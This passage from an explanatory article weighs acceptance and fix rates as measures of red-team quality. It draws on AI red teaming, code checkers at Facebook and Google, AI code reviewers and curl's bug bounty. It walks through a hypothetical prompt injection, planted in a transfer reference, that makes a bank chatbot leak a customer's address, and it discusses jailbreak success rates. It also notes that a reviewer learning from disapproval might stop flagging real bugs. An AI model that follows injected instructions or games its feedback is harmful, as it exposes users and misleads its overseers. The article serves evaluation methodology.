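# Acceptance and Fix Rates as Measures of Red-Team Quality

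## From finding to fix: the stages and the rates

A red team attacks a system to find its flaws and reports them to whoever can repair it. The team may consist of people, software or both, and it works on the owner's behalf or at least in good faith. The colour comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there through Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation to the US National Security Agency, which had red teams attack classified computer systems in the 1980s. When the target is an AI model, the tester often attacks it just by talking to it, rewording a request until the model does something its developer has forbidden.

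Red teams do not usually repair what they find. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes a division of labour that AI testing could adopt from cybersecurity, in which the red team demonstrates the flaw and argues fairly for the risk it poses, and the host organisation works with the team to develop and implement a remedy. The number of findings the host accepts and fixes therefore provides some evidence about the quality of the red team's work, but it also reflects the host's own conduct.

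### One finding, followed to the end

Suppose a bank hires a red team to attack its customer-service chatbot. An attack program sends thousands of messages overnight and flags 200 transcripts as suspicious. Each is a candidate, a possible finding that nobody has checked yet. In one, the program had planted an instruction in the reference line of a small transfer. When the chatbot read the payment history, it followed the instruction and printed another customer's home address.

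A tester then triages the finding. She repeats the transfer several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. She checks that the address belongs to a real customer and that the model did not make it up, searches earlier reports for duplicates, and rates how much harm the flaw could do. Most candidates go no further. The address leak passes triage, so the team writes a report with the steps to reproduce it, the evidence and a severity rating.

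The bank acknowledges the report, which means only that somebody has received it. The bank accepts the finding later, after its engineers do their own triage and agree that this is a flaw of the kind reported. They might instead have called it a duplicate or not a flaw. They might also have marked it "won't fix", meaning that they agree the flaw is real but will leave it in place. In this case they write a filter that strips instructions out of payment references, and the finding now has a fix.

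The bank does not yet have a verified fix. To verify one, the red team has to repeat the attack and try close variants, such as putting the same instruction in another language or in the payee's name. If the instruction still works in the payee's name, the bank has closed only one route to the flaw. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security of AI developers, asks for explicit rules at this stage: retests that confirm fixes, deadlines that depend on severity, and criteria for deciding when a finding points to a systemic problem that no single patch will fix.

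### The rates and their denominators

Say the team reports 50 findings from the whole exercise. An independent reviewer checks all 50 and confirms that 40 are real, which makes them valid findings. The bank accepts 30 and fixes 18, and 12 of the fixes pass a retest.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (precision) | Findings confirmed as real | Findings reviewed | 40/50 = 80% |
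| Acceptance rate | Findings accepted | Findings reported | 30/50 = 60% |
| Fix rate | Findings fixed | Findings reported | 18/50 = 36% |
| Fix rate among accepted findings | Findings fixed | Findings accepted | 18/30 = 60% |
| Verified fix rate | Fixes that passed a retest | Findings reported | 12/50 = 24% |

The fix rate depends heavily on the denominator. The bank's 18 fixes are 60% of the flaws it accepted but 9% of the 200 candidates, so the bank could truthfully report the first figure and a critic of the red team could truthfully cite the second.

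Precision is the share of checked findings that are real, 40 out of 50 in this example. Some programmes publish it as the "true positive rate", but statisticians normally use that name for coverage, the share of real flaws that a test catches. If the chatbot contains 160 flaws and the team found 40 of them, coverage is 25%. Outside an artificial test, nobody knows the total number of flaws, so researchers use substitutes. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, scores coverage by how many of six threat categories an automated attacker triggers. This can be measured, but it doesn't show how many flaws remain inside each category.

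Severity is a rating of how much harm a flaw could do. Without it, a leaked home address and a rude greeting each count as one finding. Censoring occurs when findings are still open, so their repair times are unknown. If the bank accepts a report on Friday and the flaw is still open when somebody counts the fixes on Monday, the count can't show how long the repair will take. Treating every open finding as a failure will make recent work look worse than old work.

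### Which part belongs to whom

The fix rate splits into three factors, where the vertical bar means "given that":

fix rate = P(valid) × P(accepted | valid) × P(fixed | accepted)

For the bank, this gives 40/50 × 30/40 × 18/30, or 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.36. The equation is exact only if the stages nest, meaning that the recipient accepts no false findings and fixes only findings it has accepted. In practice, an overworked engineer sometimes accepts a false finding, or disputes a report and then quietly fixes the flaw. In either case, the true fix rate is higher than the product.

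P(valid) depends mostly on the tester, who decides what to check and what to send. The owner also has some influence, since it sets the scope of the exercise and defines what counts as a flaw. P(accepted | valid) depends largely on the recipient, including its policies, which attackers it worries about and how carefully it reads reports. P(fixed | accepted) depends on the recipient's budget, its engineers and their other work.

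The fix rate also depends on whether a repair exists. Many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues point out. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier misreads them, for over a decade with little progress on robustness. An excellent report on such a flaw may be accepted and the flaw left unfixed, with nobody at fault.

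The overall fix rate is a weak measure of a team's skill, as changing one party at a time shows. If the same 50 reports go to a second bank, which accepts 20 of the 40 valid findings and fixes 5, the fix rate falls from 36% to 10% although the testers did nothing differently. A weaker team might send the first bank 50 reports, of which only 25 are valid, in a quiet month when the engineers accept 24 and fix 22. Its fix rate would be 44%, so ranking the two teams by fix rate at the first bank would put the weaker one on top.

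Something like this has happened outside invented banks. Nasr and colleagues found an attack that made ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, and they told OpenAI. According to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that the attack would succeed less often and banned it in the terms of use, but only once the researchers had published, 90 days after first notifying the company. A count on day 60 would have recorded the finding as open. Google, as Sinha and colleagues recount, later released models with the same vulnerability. The quality of the original research was the same in both cases. (Whether "less often" amounts to a fix is a further question, and the answer changes the numerator.)

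The split is imperfect because testers can also affect the two later factors. A tester who writes clear steps, rates severity honestly and suggests a workable remedy will probably raise both. A tester who knows that the fix rate is the score and reports only what is easy to repair will probably raise them too. Separating these effects requires a study that holds one party constant, and published fix rates seldom come from such studies.

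### Why not count successful attacks?

The attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, is an obvious alternative. It doesn't depend on a recipient's response, so a tester can compute it right after testing. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls it a standard metric across the literature. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses it to measure how effective a red-teaming method is, alongside a score for how far each attack progressed. Vendors also use it in their headline results. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) report a rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout model, using their company's own attack agent.

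Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of such figures do not support the conclusions people draw from them. On their account, an observed success rate is only an estimate of an underlying probability, which is what people want to compare. That probability has no definite meaning until the researchers have specified what counts as success, what range of harmful goals the attacker draws from, and what conditions the attacker works under. For a comparison to be sound, the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the observed rates must measure them accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled.

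They find the same mistake in a well-known study of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one, both tested on Llama 2 13B Chat. With the established method, they generated one response to each harmful request. With their own, they generated 392, eight under each of 49 model settings, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising. With that many tries, even a weak attack looks strong. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

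Chouldechova and colleagues tested how far repetition alone would go. They took 160 harmful requests from another study and put each one, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a setting that makes its answers highly random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that even the best method did only slightly better than repetition.

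Measurement can fail even when the definitions match. Some "harmful" requests in that same set are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of its ten requests about political activities, the reviewers found one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven borderline cases and two that plainly would not. Then there is the judge, usually another language model, which decides whether each attack worked. If α is the true probability of success, the rate that researchers should expect to observe is

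(share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α).

In one worked example, two systems are equally vulnerable (α = 0.5), and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system, the observed rates are 60% and 46%. A reader would wrongly conclude that one system is safer.

The wording of the testers' instructions also affects the attack success rate. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports 22,500 attacks by a single attacker model, which worked from 45 versions of the instructions against five target models. Naming a different domain of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and switching to a different target model shifted them by about 1.31. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the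 instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't, but the examples came with particular templates, which may explain part of the difference. The study relied mainly on one attacker and one automated judge, so the exact factors may not carry over to human teams. According to the paper, a success rate published without its instructions cannot be interpreted.

Chouldechova and colleagues still accept comparisons of attack success rates that meet both requirements, and they exempt exercises that only aim to show that a failure is possible. But the limits on comparison help explain why people look at what happens to a finding after it is reported. A fix costs the recipient money, so it is some evidence that the finding mattered to someone other than the tester.

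But the same objections apply to counts taken at later stages. The recipient is now the judge, so the equation above applies to acceptance almost unchanged, with P(valid) replacing α and the recipient's rates of accepting real and false findings replacing the judge's error rates. Two equally precise teams will get different acceptance rates if their recipients err differently.

### The missing second half of the report

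For some time, there was little data on what happened to red-team findings about AI systems after they were reported. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, which were run on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and at the hacker conference DEF CON. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three published examples of their findings. Where the model was publicly available, details of the mitigation were often missing, and there was no standard for reporting whether it had helped. Developers' public responses to the research papers were muted and mixed, and most of the vulnerabilities persisted.

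The survey rests on public documents, so the companies may have repaired more than they disclosed. Still, an outsider could not have calculated a fix rate from most of these reports, because they did not state how many findings were fixed. The survey warns that red teaming could become just a stamp of approval. It proposes that every report state at least the resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set in advance, what mitigation followed, and what other evaluations the system underwent. Its questions for future exercises include who is in charge of the mitigation and how anyone will test that it works.

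Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to close the same gap internally. They say an organisation should track the issues its red team identifies, rank them by risk, mitigate them and verify that the fixes do not introduce new problems. Otherwise, they write, the exercise is merely performative. They add that organisations do not need to address every risk a red team identifies. An organisation that considers a minor flaw and decides not to fix it may be acting sensibly, so a fix rate of 100% is not a natural target.

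### Three questions that one rate cannot settle

People who quote a fix rate tend to want it to show whether the tester was good, whether the exercise was useful to the recipient, and whether the system is now safer. The answers to these three questions can easily differ.

A tester's skill shows in the precision of their reports, the severity of the flaws they find and, where anyone can estimate it, their coverage for a given amount of effort. The fix rate reflects precision through P(valid) but barely reflects severity or coverage. For example, a tester who spends a month on the bank's chatbot and reports only one flaw, trivial but certain to be valid, will score 100% if the bank fixes it.

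Counts of fixes are best suited to measuring how useful reports are to the recipient, though the number and severity of the fixes matter more than the percentage. Eighteen repairs from 50 reports help the bank more than two from two, unless the effort of reading the other 32 reports outweighed the benefit of the repairs. Fix counts also miss some benefits. For example, a report of a flaw that has no remedy can still lead the bank to keep customer addresses out of the chatbot's reach. In *A smarter way to measure red team impact*, a company blog post updated in February 2026, Adobe asks whether a red-team programme is meaningfully improving defences and concedes that for many security leaders its value remains elusive.

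Safety is the hardest of the three, because it depends on the flaws that remain. A verified fix shows that one flaw and its close variants are gone, but not how many others the team missed. A clean retest is also weak evidence when failures are rare. If the address leak now occurs once in a thousand attempts, a tester who tries a hundred times will miss it about nine times in ten. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a general limit from this problem. Above a calculable rate of harm, a benchmark of modest size can certify a category of behaviour to a stated standard of evidence, and a clean result then carries more weight than a single reproduced failure. Below that rate, no fixed set of test prompts of feasible size can do this, at least while the trials are roughly independent. Kaur checked eight evaluation suites against the limit and found them adequate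 for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

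## Code checkers at Facebook and Google: where the fix rate came from

By 2009, Google was counting how many of the flaws reported to its engineers they fixed. The reports came from static analysis tools, which look for likely mistakes in source code without running it. Such a tool is not a red team, because it doesn't attack anything, but its makers also depend on other people to fix what it finds. A large software company also records every change to its code, so it can check what happened after each report.

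### Infer, overnight and in code review

Facebook acquired Infer, its best-known checker, when it bought the London start-up Monoidics in 2013. Infer looks for errors such as null dereferences, where the code follows a pointer that points to nothing, which on a phone usually crashes the app. The null value may pass through several procedures before it does any harm, so a programmer who reads one file at a time can easily miss the bug.

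At first, Infer ran once a night over all of Facebook's Android code. The Infer team went through the resulting issues by hand and assigned 20 to 30 to the programmers who seemed best able to resolve them. The fix rate was close to zero, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false.

The team then moved Infer into code review, where Facebook programmers submit each change, called a diff, for colleagues to read before it joins the main code. Infer analysed each diff, typically within 15 to 20 minutes, and posted its findings as comments alongside those of the human reviewers. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed.

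Facebook's programmers were less surprised than the Infer team. They explained that a report about code they aren't working on makes them switch from one problem to another, whereas during review they are already thinking about the code. The other reason was relevance, since a bug in a new diff almost certainly concerns the person who wrote the diff, while an old bug may belong to somebody who has left the company.

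Suppose that exactly 80% of Infer's reports were real and that programmers fixed only real bugs. A fix rate of 70% then means they fixed seven of every eight real bugs during code review, after fixing almost none from the overnight list. Of the three factors that make up the fix rate, the tester's stayed the same, so the whole change came from the recipients' two. A manager who scored Infer by its fix rate would have judged the same analysis worthless at first and excellent later.

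This was not a controlled experiment, though, and the overnight sample was small. The two sets of findings also differed, because the overnight list covered old bugs, while in code review Infer reports only the problems that a diff introduces. Old bugs have already survived testing and use, so they tend to matter less. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey in which developers judged 74% of the issues they met while compiling new code to be real problems, against 21% of those in code already checked in. This difference may explain some of Infer's improvement, but probably not all of it. If Facebook's programmers had judged old code the same way, they would have seen four to six real problems among those 20 to 30 issues, but they fixed almost none.

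A high fix rate doesn't always depend on code review. The Infer team reported 15 bugs to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and its maintainers fixed all 15. Evidently, a short list of bugs in security-critical code can have a high fix rate even when outsiders report them.

Infer's fix rate also varied with the kind of bug. Facebook put it at around 80% in an early post. RacerD, a later addition, finds data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one is writing to it. Its fix rate was roughly 50% in the period to March 2018. Programmers said they appreciated these reports because data races are hard to debug, and an engineer on the Android app said the team could not have made its News Feed multithreaded without Infer. RacerD's reports may well have been more valuable than Infer's earlier ones, despite the lower fix rate.

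### Sapienz and the crash that stops happening

Facebook's other bug finder, Sapienz, runs the app to make it crash. It generates sequences of taps and other inputs, keeps the ones that reach more code or cause more crashes with fewer steps, and creates new sequences from them. When the app crashes, the programmer responsible receives a trace of the procedures that were running and a video of the steps. *Deploying Search Based Software Engineering with Sapienz at Facebook* (Alshahwan, Gao and colleagues, 2018) reports a fix rate of about 75% and calls this a likely lower bound.

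They call it a bound because it is hard to tell when somebody has fixed a crash. Sapienz keeps testing to check whether the crash comes back. Under a protocol the team was trying out, a crash counts as provisionally fixed if it has not recurred during a "cooling window". If it also does not recur during a second period, the "resurrection window", the team treats it as permanently fixed. The team chose the two windows so that the true number of fixes would probably lie between the provisional count and the final one.

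Sapienz first has to decide which crashes are the same. It groups them coarsely, by the main procedure involved, so if a programmer fixes one bug and a different bug then crashes the same procedure, the first fix appears to have failed. Alshahwan and colleagues accepted this undercount because a finer method would have sent programmers many reports of the same fault. Flaky tests can also cause an overcount. Many tests fail on some runs and pass on others, so a rare crash could be absent from both windows even though nobody had touched the code. The 75% is a lower bound only if the undercount is larger than the overcount.

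Censoring also affects the count of fixes. On the team's chart of the first thousand or so crashes, the line for fixes tapers off towards the end because programmers had less time to deal with the latest crashes, and no crash can count as fixed until its cooling window has passed.

Facebook's size probably also helped the fix rate. Sapienz tests the app on emulators, which imitate phones in software, and an emulator can produce a crash that no real phone would. But Facebook has 2.2 billion monthly users, so almost any crash on an emulator will also happen on somebody's device, and the company's programmers treat nearly all of them as real. A programmer at a firm with ten thousand customers could reasonably ignore some of the same reports.

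### Google's effective false positive

Google had its own failures before it settled on a way to judge its tools. In 2006, a small team began running FindBugs, an academic checker for Java code, over the company's code every night. The results went onto a dashboard that few engineers visited. The team next sorted the warnings by hand and filed bug reports, and in May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week working through the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640. Sadowski and colleagues report this as 16% of the reviewed warnings, which is just under 7% of all the warnings. They conclude that many warnings described real bugs that were not important enough to fix.

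The third attempt showed FindBugs warnings during code review, where Infer later did so well, but it also failed. Despite the good timing, engineers lost confidence in the tool because too many warnings were useless to them, and personal settings meant that colleagues could see different warnings about the same code. Google ended the integration in 2011.

Google's tool builders came to judge a checker by its effective false positives, which are reports after which the developer takes no positive action, whether or not the report is correct. A book by Google on its engineering practices describes a check for Java programmers who search a table's values when they meant to search its keys. If the programmer did mean the values, the warning is mistaken. But the check also prompts them to use a more explicit command, and if they do so to make the code clearer, the mistaken warning counts as a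 success. A report of a real fault counts as a failure if the programmer doesn't understand the fault and so leaves it alone.

At Google, a check that stops code from compiling should produce no effective false positives, and a check that appears in code review may have a rate of up to 10%. The Google paper's lead author and her colleagues write that she chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but that it seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies.

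Google enforces the limit using a narrower measure than the definition. Its analysis platform, Tricorder, attaches buttons to each finding. A reviewer can click "Please fix", and either the reviewer or the author of the change can click "Not useful". When an analyzer's "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of its "Please fix" clicks, the Tricorder team disables it until its author improves it. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and there were about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day, about 5% as many. This ratio leaves out findings that developers read and ignore without clicking either button, although the definition counts them as effective false positives. Developers may therefore be ignoring far more than 5% of findings.

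A "Please fix" click can also lead to a change whether or not the code's author agrees with it. Reviewers typically withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment, so the author may make the change just to get the code through.

### Should developers have the last word?

There is a good case for letting programmers judge the reports. The Infer team points out that nobody has time to judge every report true or false in a codebase that changes thousands of times a day, whereas programmers' responses can be counted. Programmers also know things that an outside judge doesn't, such as whether a faulty path can ever run and how risky the repair would be. Sadowski and colleagues warn that developers who see too many useless reports stop reading the good ones. Amazon similarly counts how often a recommendation from its own code checker leads to a change within the same review.

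Developers sometimes dismiss real bugs. In 2014, Google added a check for a text-formatting function that accepts only the placeholder %s. About once a week, somebody who had used a different placeholder filed a "Not useful" complaint saying that the check had miscounted. The check was right every time. The team rewrote the message to say that the function accepts only %s, and the complaints stopped. In one respect this is clearer evidence than the Infer story that delivery affects acceptance, because the team changed only the wording, not the analysis. However, the evidence is about complaints, and the paper doesn't give the number of fixes before and after.

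Facebook found something similar. According to Alshahwan and colleagues, programmers sometimes set aside an Infer warning because they believe, sometimes wrongly, that the faulty path can't occur. When Sapienz crashes the app and traces the crash to a line that Infer had already flagged, the programmer gets a new task with evidence of the crash attached. Programmers fixed almost 100% of the bugs reported this way. Requiring a crash filters out false warnings as well as persuading programmers, so the fix rate doesn't isolate the effect of better evidence. Still, these bugs were real, and they stayed in the code after Infer flagged them until someone saw the app crash.

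A flat 10% limit also applies regardless of severity, so it could discourage checks for serious flaws that are hard to prove. Google had not prioritized more sophisticated analyses, which follow a bug from one procedure to another, and Sadowski and colleagues list the work needed to reduce false positives as one of the reasons.

Facebook tolerates more false alarms from its security checker, Zoncolan, than from a tool that comments on style. Zoncolan follows untrusted input through more than 100 million lines of code and posts its most reliable kinds of finding directly on the programmer's diff. The other findings go to people better able to judge them, with less certain ones going to a security engineer on call and the rest going into a list for specialists.

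Facebook put Zoncolan's "action rate" at around 80%, but this isn't comparable with Infer's fix rate, because an action on the specialists' list can mean only that a security engineer has opened a task for the product team. Facebook also tracked what Zoncolan missed. Outside bug reports, manual reviews and other methods had found about 11 vulnerabilities of kinds that the tool was supposed to catch. Zoncolan had detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook knew about. These figures give some indication of coverage, though they include only bugs that somebody found.

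### Warnings that disappear

Academic researchers rarely have this kind of company data, so they use the public histories of open-source projects. They run a checker over successive versions of the code. They label a warning "actionable" if it disappears in a later version, on the assumption that somebody acted on it, and a false alarm if it is still there in the last version.

Facebook similarly counts an Infer warning as acted on when an update to the diff during code review removes it. But the programmer has just seen that warning and changes the code soon afterwards. In an open-source history, the programmers may never have seen the warning, because the researchers ran the tool years later.

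Gao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough*, show that false warnings can be labelled "actionable". In a C project called open62541, Infer warned that a pointer might be null, although the code already checked for this. A programmer later reorganised some data structures, and the warning got the label because it vanished as a side effect. In another project, libevhtp, a warning about a leaked network connection got the same label because a programmer had repaired the leak.

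The opposite error is to count a real bug as a false alarm because nobody fixed it. Gao and colleagues, following earlier work, treat a warning as false if it has remained for more than two years. Some of those warnings will be real bugs that no programmer noticed, or that the maintainers knew about and decided not to fix.

The first error was large. From 500 popular C projects, Gao and colleagues collected 1,889 "actionable" warnings, meaning ones that later disappeared, and 39,052 supposed false alarms. Of the actionable warnings they checked by hand, only 19.5% pointed to real bugs. Counting every disappearance as a fix gives this dataset a fix rate of 4.6%. If the same share holds for all the actionable warnings, fewer than 1% of the warnings in the dataset pointed to real bugs and then disappeared. Researchers had also used such labels to train and test software that picks out the warnings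 worth reading. A high score on that test may largely mean that the software can predict which warnings will disappear.

Gao and colleagues try to improve the label by looking at why the warning went away. They compare the code change with typical repairs for that kind of bug and search the programmer's description of the change for words that suggest a fix. A word tied to the type of warning, such as "leak", scores three points, the name of the variable or function involved scores two, and a general word such as "fix" scores one. About 80% of the warnings the method rated as probable bugs were real. The researchers then trained a model on the new labels and reported its top ten warnings from each of six projects to the developers. By the time of the paper, the developers had confirmed 27 as real bugs, or at least 45% of the reports, since there were at most 60. The method rescores only warnings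 that disappeared, so any real bugs among the other 39,052 are still labeled as false alarms.

### AI code reviewers

Language models now do some of this work. An AI code reviewer reads a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) and comments on possible bugs. Its makers tend to judge it much as Facebook judged Infer, by the share of comments that lead to a change.

OpenAI has a reviewer built on Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that when it comments, authors address the comment with a code change in 52.7% of cases. They don't explain how OpenAI decides that a change answers a comment. They do explain why the reviewer holds back some findings. A comment is worth making, on their account, only if the following quantity is positive:

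P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

As an invented example, suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and that the annoyance of a false alarm is as bad as losing another ten. If catching a real bug saves an hour, the comment is worthwhile when it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. If catching the bug saves only two minutes, the comment isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to be correct. The acceptable share of false alarms therefore depends on how serious the flaws are, and a reviewer that looks for serious flaws could do its job well even with a low acceptance rate.

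OpenAI also found that 46% of the reviewer's comments led to a change on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues treat the similar rates as a sign, though not a clean measurement, that the reviewer still works when it checks code from the same underlying model. The percentages aren't enough to establish this, because the reviewer may be slightly less accurate on Codex's code, or people who give tasks to Codex may respond differently to comments on it. The comparison also leaves out any bugs that the model missed both when writing the code and when reviewing it.

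Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, publishes higher figures for its reviewer, Bugbot. When Bugbot left its trial phase in July 2025, users had resolved 52% of the bugs it reported by the time they merged the pull request. By April 2026, according to Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, the figure was 78%. Cursor used a language model as the judge of whether each comment had been addressed by then, and it applied the same test to its competitors on public code:

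| Reviewer | Comments resolved | Pull requests analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 78.13% | 50,310 |
| Greptile | 63.49% | 11,419 |
| CodeRabbit | 48.96% | 33,487 |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.69% | 24,336 |
| Codex | 45.07% | 19,384 |
| Gemini Code Assist | 30.93% | 21,031 |

Cursor has an obvious interest in this ranking. Each product also reviewed different pull requests for different programmers, so the scores depend on the programmers as well as the products. Codex scores about eight percentage points lower here than in OpenAI's own account. Some of that gap may come from the code and some from the judge, which, like the judges of jailbreaks, can err in either direction.

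Zhao writes that the 48% of findings left unresolved in July 2025 were false positives. This is a stronger claim than Google's, because Google's word "effective" allowed for correct reports that developers ignored. A programmer might agree with a comment but merge anyway, intending to fix the bug the next week, and Zhao would count that comment as a false positive.

Cursor says that 40 major experiments raised the share of Bugbot's flagged bugs that were resolved from 52% to over 70%, while the average number of bugs flagged per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2 resolved bugs per run at the start and 0.5 at the end, which suggests that Bugbot did not raise its rate merely by holding back riskier findings. These figures don't include severity, so we can't tell from them whether the additional bugs were important. Bugbot can also now write fixes itself, which makes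 repairs easier and could raise the rate even if the findings stayed the same. Cursor reports that over 35% of these fixes end up in the pull request.

Cursor also aims to raise the resolution rate. The company tries a change to Bugbot, measures the rate and ships the change if the rate goes up. Since April 2026, Bugbot has also generated its own rules from programmers' reactions and replies, and it can drop a rule that attracts consistently negative feedback. Google's engineers answered the complaints about their %s check by rewriting its message, but a system that learns from disapproval might instead learn to stop reporting the bug. Bugbot also learns from human reviewers' comments about issues it missed, which can correct this error, but only if a reviewer notices the bug.

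## The curl project: one team's verdicts on the reports it receives

At Facebook and Google, programmers judged reports from tools their employers ran, about code they were paid to work on. Open-source projects get many of their security reports from strangers. One of them, curl, publishes most of the reports it receives along with its verdicts, so outsiders can track how one team's acceptance rate has changed over the years and look for the reasons.

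### Bug or vulnerability?

curl transfers data over the Internet. People can run it as a command, and other programs can use it as a library called libcurl. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads its development, built it up from a download tool of little more than a hundred lines that a Brazilian student, Rafael Sagula, put online in 1996. It now has about 176,000 lines of code. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles.

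Stenberg (2026) lists seven members of the curl security team. They decide whether each report describes a vulnerability and, if so, rate it low, medium, high or critical. They can't know how each user runs curl, so they judge the severity from curl's side alone. A confirmed vulnerability gets an advisory and a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known security flaws. In *a CVE dispute* (2026), Stenberg explains that curl has the authority to assign these numbers for its own code. It therefore has more control over acceptance than most recipients of reports do.

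When a report describes a real mistake that can't do users any significant harm, the team calls it "just a bug". The line is hard to draw. In March 2022, somebody reported that a server could close the connection in the middle of a message and leave curl checking it endlessly, using up processor time. Stenberg saw the reporter's point but decided that this was not a vulnerability, because the only programs seriously affected already allowed a transfer to go on forever. The reporter disagreed. The project treated the repair as an ordinary bug fix, so the finding would count as rejected in the acceptance rate and as fixed in the fix rate.

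### The fall in 2025 and the recovery

In April 2019, curl began a bug bounty, a standing offer of money for vulnerability reports, on the HackerOne platform. Since then, Stenberg has published several figures for the share of reports that the team confirmed. The first two periods below overlap.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to spring 2022 | 129 | 17 (13%) |
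| Start of the bounty to about January 2024 | 415 | 64 (15%) |
| 2025 | More than double the earlier pace | Below 5% |
| First weeks of January 2026 | 20 | 0 |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 pace | 15–16% |

Stenberg blames most of the drop in 2025 on "AI slop", meaning unchecked reports written by a language model. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he examines one that named a function curl doesn't have and included a made-up record of a crash. He also suspected that researchers had found the easiest flaws in the bounty's first five years, and he thought that reports written by people were getting worse too.

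Infer's fix rate jumped when Facebook changed how it delivered the reports. At curl, the 2025 drop in the acceptance rate seems to be due mainly to the people sending reports, because Stenberg describes no comparable change in how the team judged them that year. An acceptance rate can therefore be evidence about the testers, provided that the recipient handles reports the same way throughout.

The bounty ended on February 1, 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the confirmed rate was back at 15–16%, with about twice as many reports as in 2025. Doubling the reports and at least tripling the confirmed rate yields at least six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities per month. Stenberg said the team had confirmed 81 for the year by mid-November.

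The acceptance rate returned to its old level even though a larger share of reports pointed to something real. Of the first 415 reports, 77 were "informative", which usually meant an ordinary bug. Together with the confirmed vulnerabilities, these made up about a third of all reports. In 2026, before the autumn, about 43% of reports were ordinary bugs. If the April rate of confirmed vulnerabilities held over the same months, nearly 60% of reports pointed to something real.

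### What the money did

The bounty gave people a reason to look for flaws when finding one took days of skilled work. Rewards averaged roughly $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability, so a report with a 2% chance of success had an expected value of about $23 to its sender. Few people would spend two days reading C code for $23, but someone who can get a plausible report from a chatbot in five minutes might well send many of them.

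Checking false reports takes up the team's time. In December 2023, someone submitted a neatly written report of a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Stenberg read the relevant code three times without finding the error, then asked the reporter where it was. The reporter gave a series of invented answers, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon. He has since argued that a well-written false report is a greater burden than an obviously bad one because it takes longer to rule out.

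A bounty also gives reporters a reason to argue over borderline cases, since curl's rules paid for vulnerabilities but not for bugs. Stenberg complained of people who went to great lengths to present a finding as critical but made no effort to help fix it. Ending the payments only partly removes this motive, because a CVE in software as widely used as curl still looks good on a researcher's record.

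ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying he stopped the payments to remove the incentive to send in poorly researched reports. He hoped the best researchers would keep reporting anyway. The flow of reports did dry up in February, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and he wasn't sure which change was responsible. On March 1 the project went back to HackerOne, still without paying. It then received more reports than ever, and this time most of them were good.

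There is only weak evidence that ending the bounty led to the better reports, because AI tools improved over the same months. When Stenberg informally polled other maintainers, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend, and it's unlikely that all of those projects had just ended a bounty. The bounty doesn't fully explain the flood of 2025 either. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volume had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg still suspects that money was a large part of the problem, and he leaves open why curl had it worse. The sequence does show fairly clearly that curl didn't need to pay to receive a great many reports once AI had made flaws easy to find.

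### May 2026: five claims, one vulnerability

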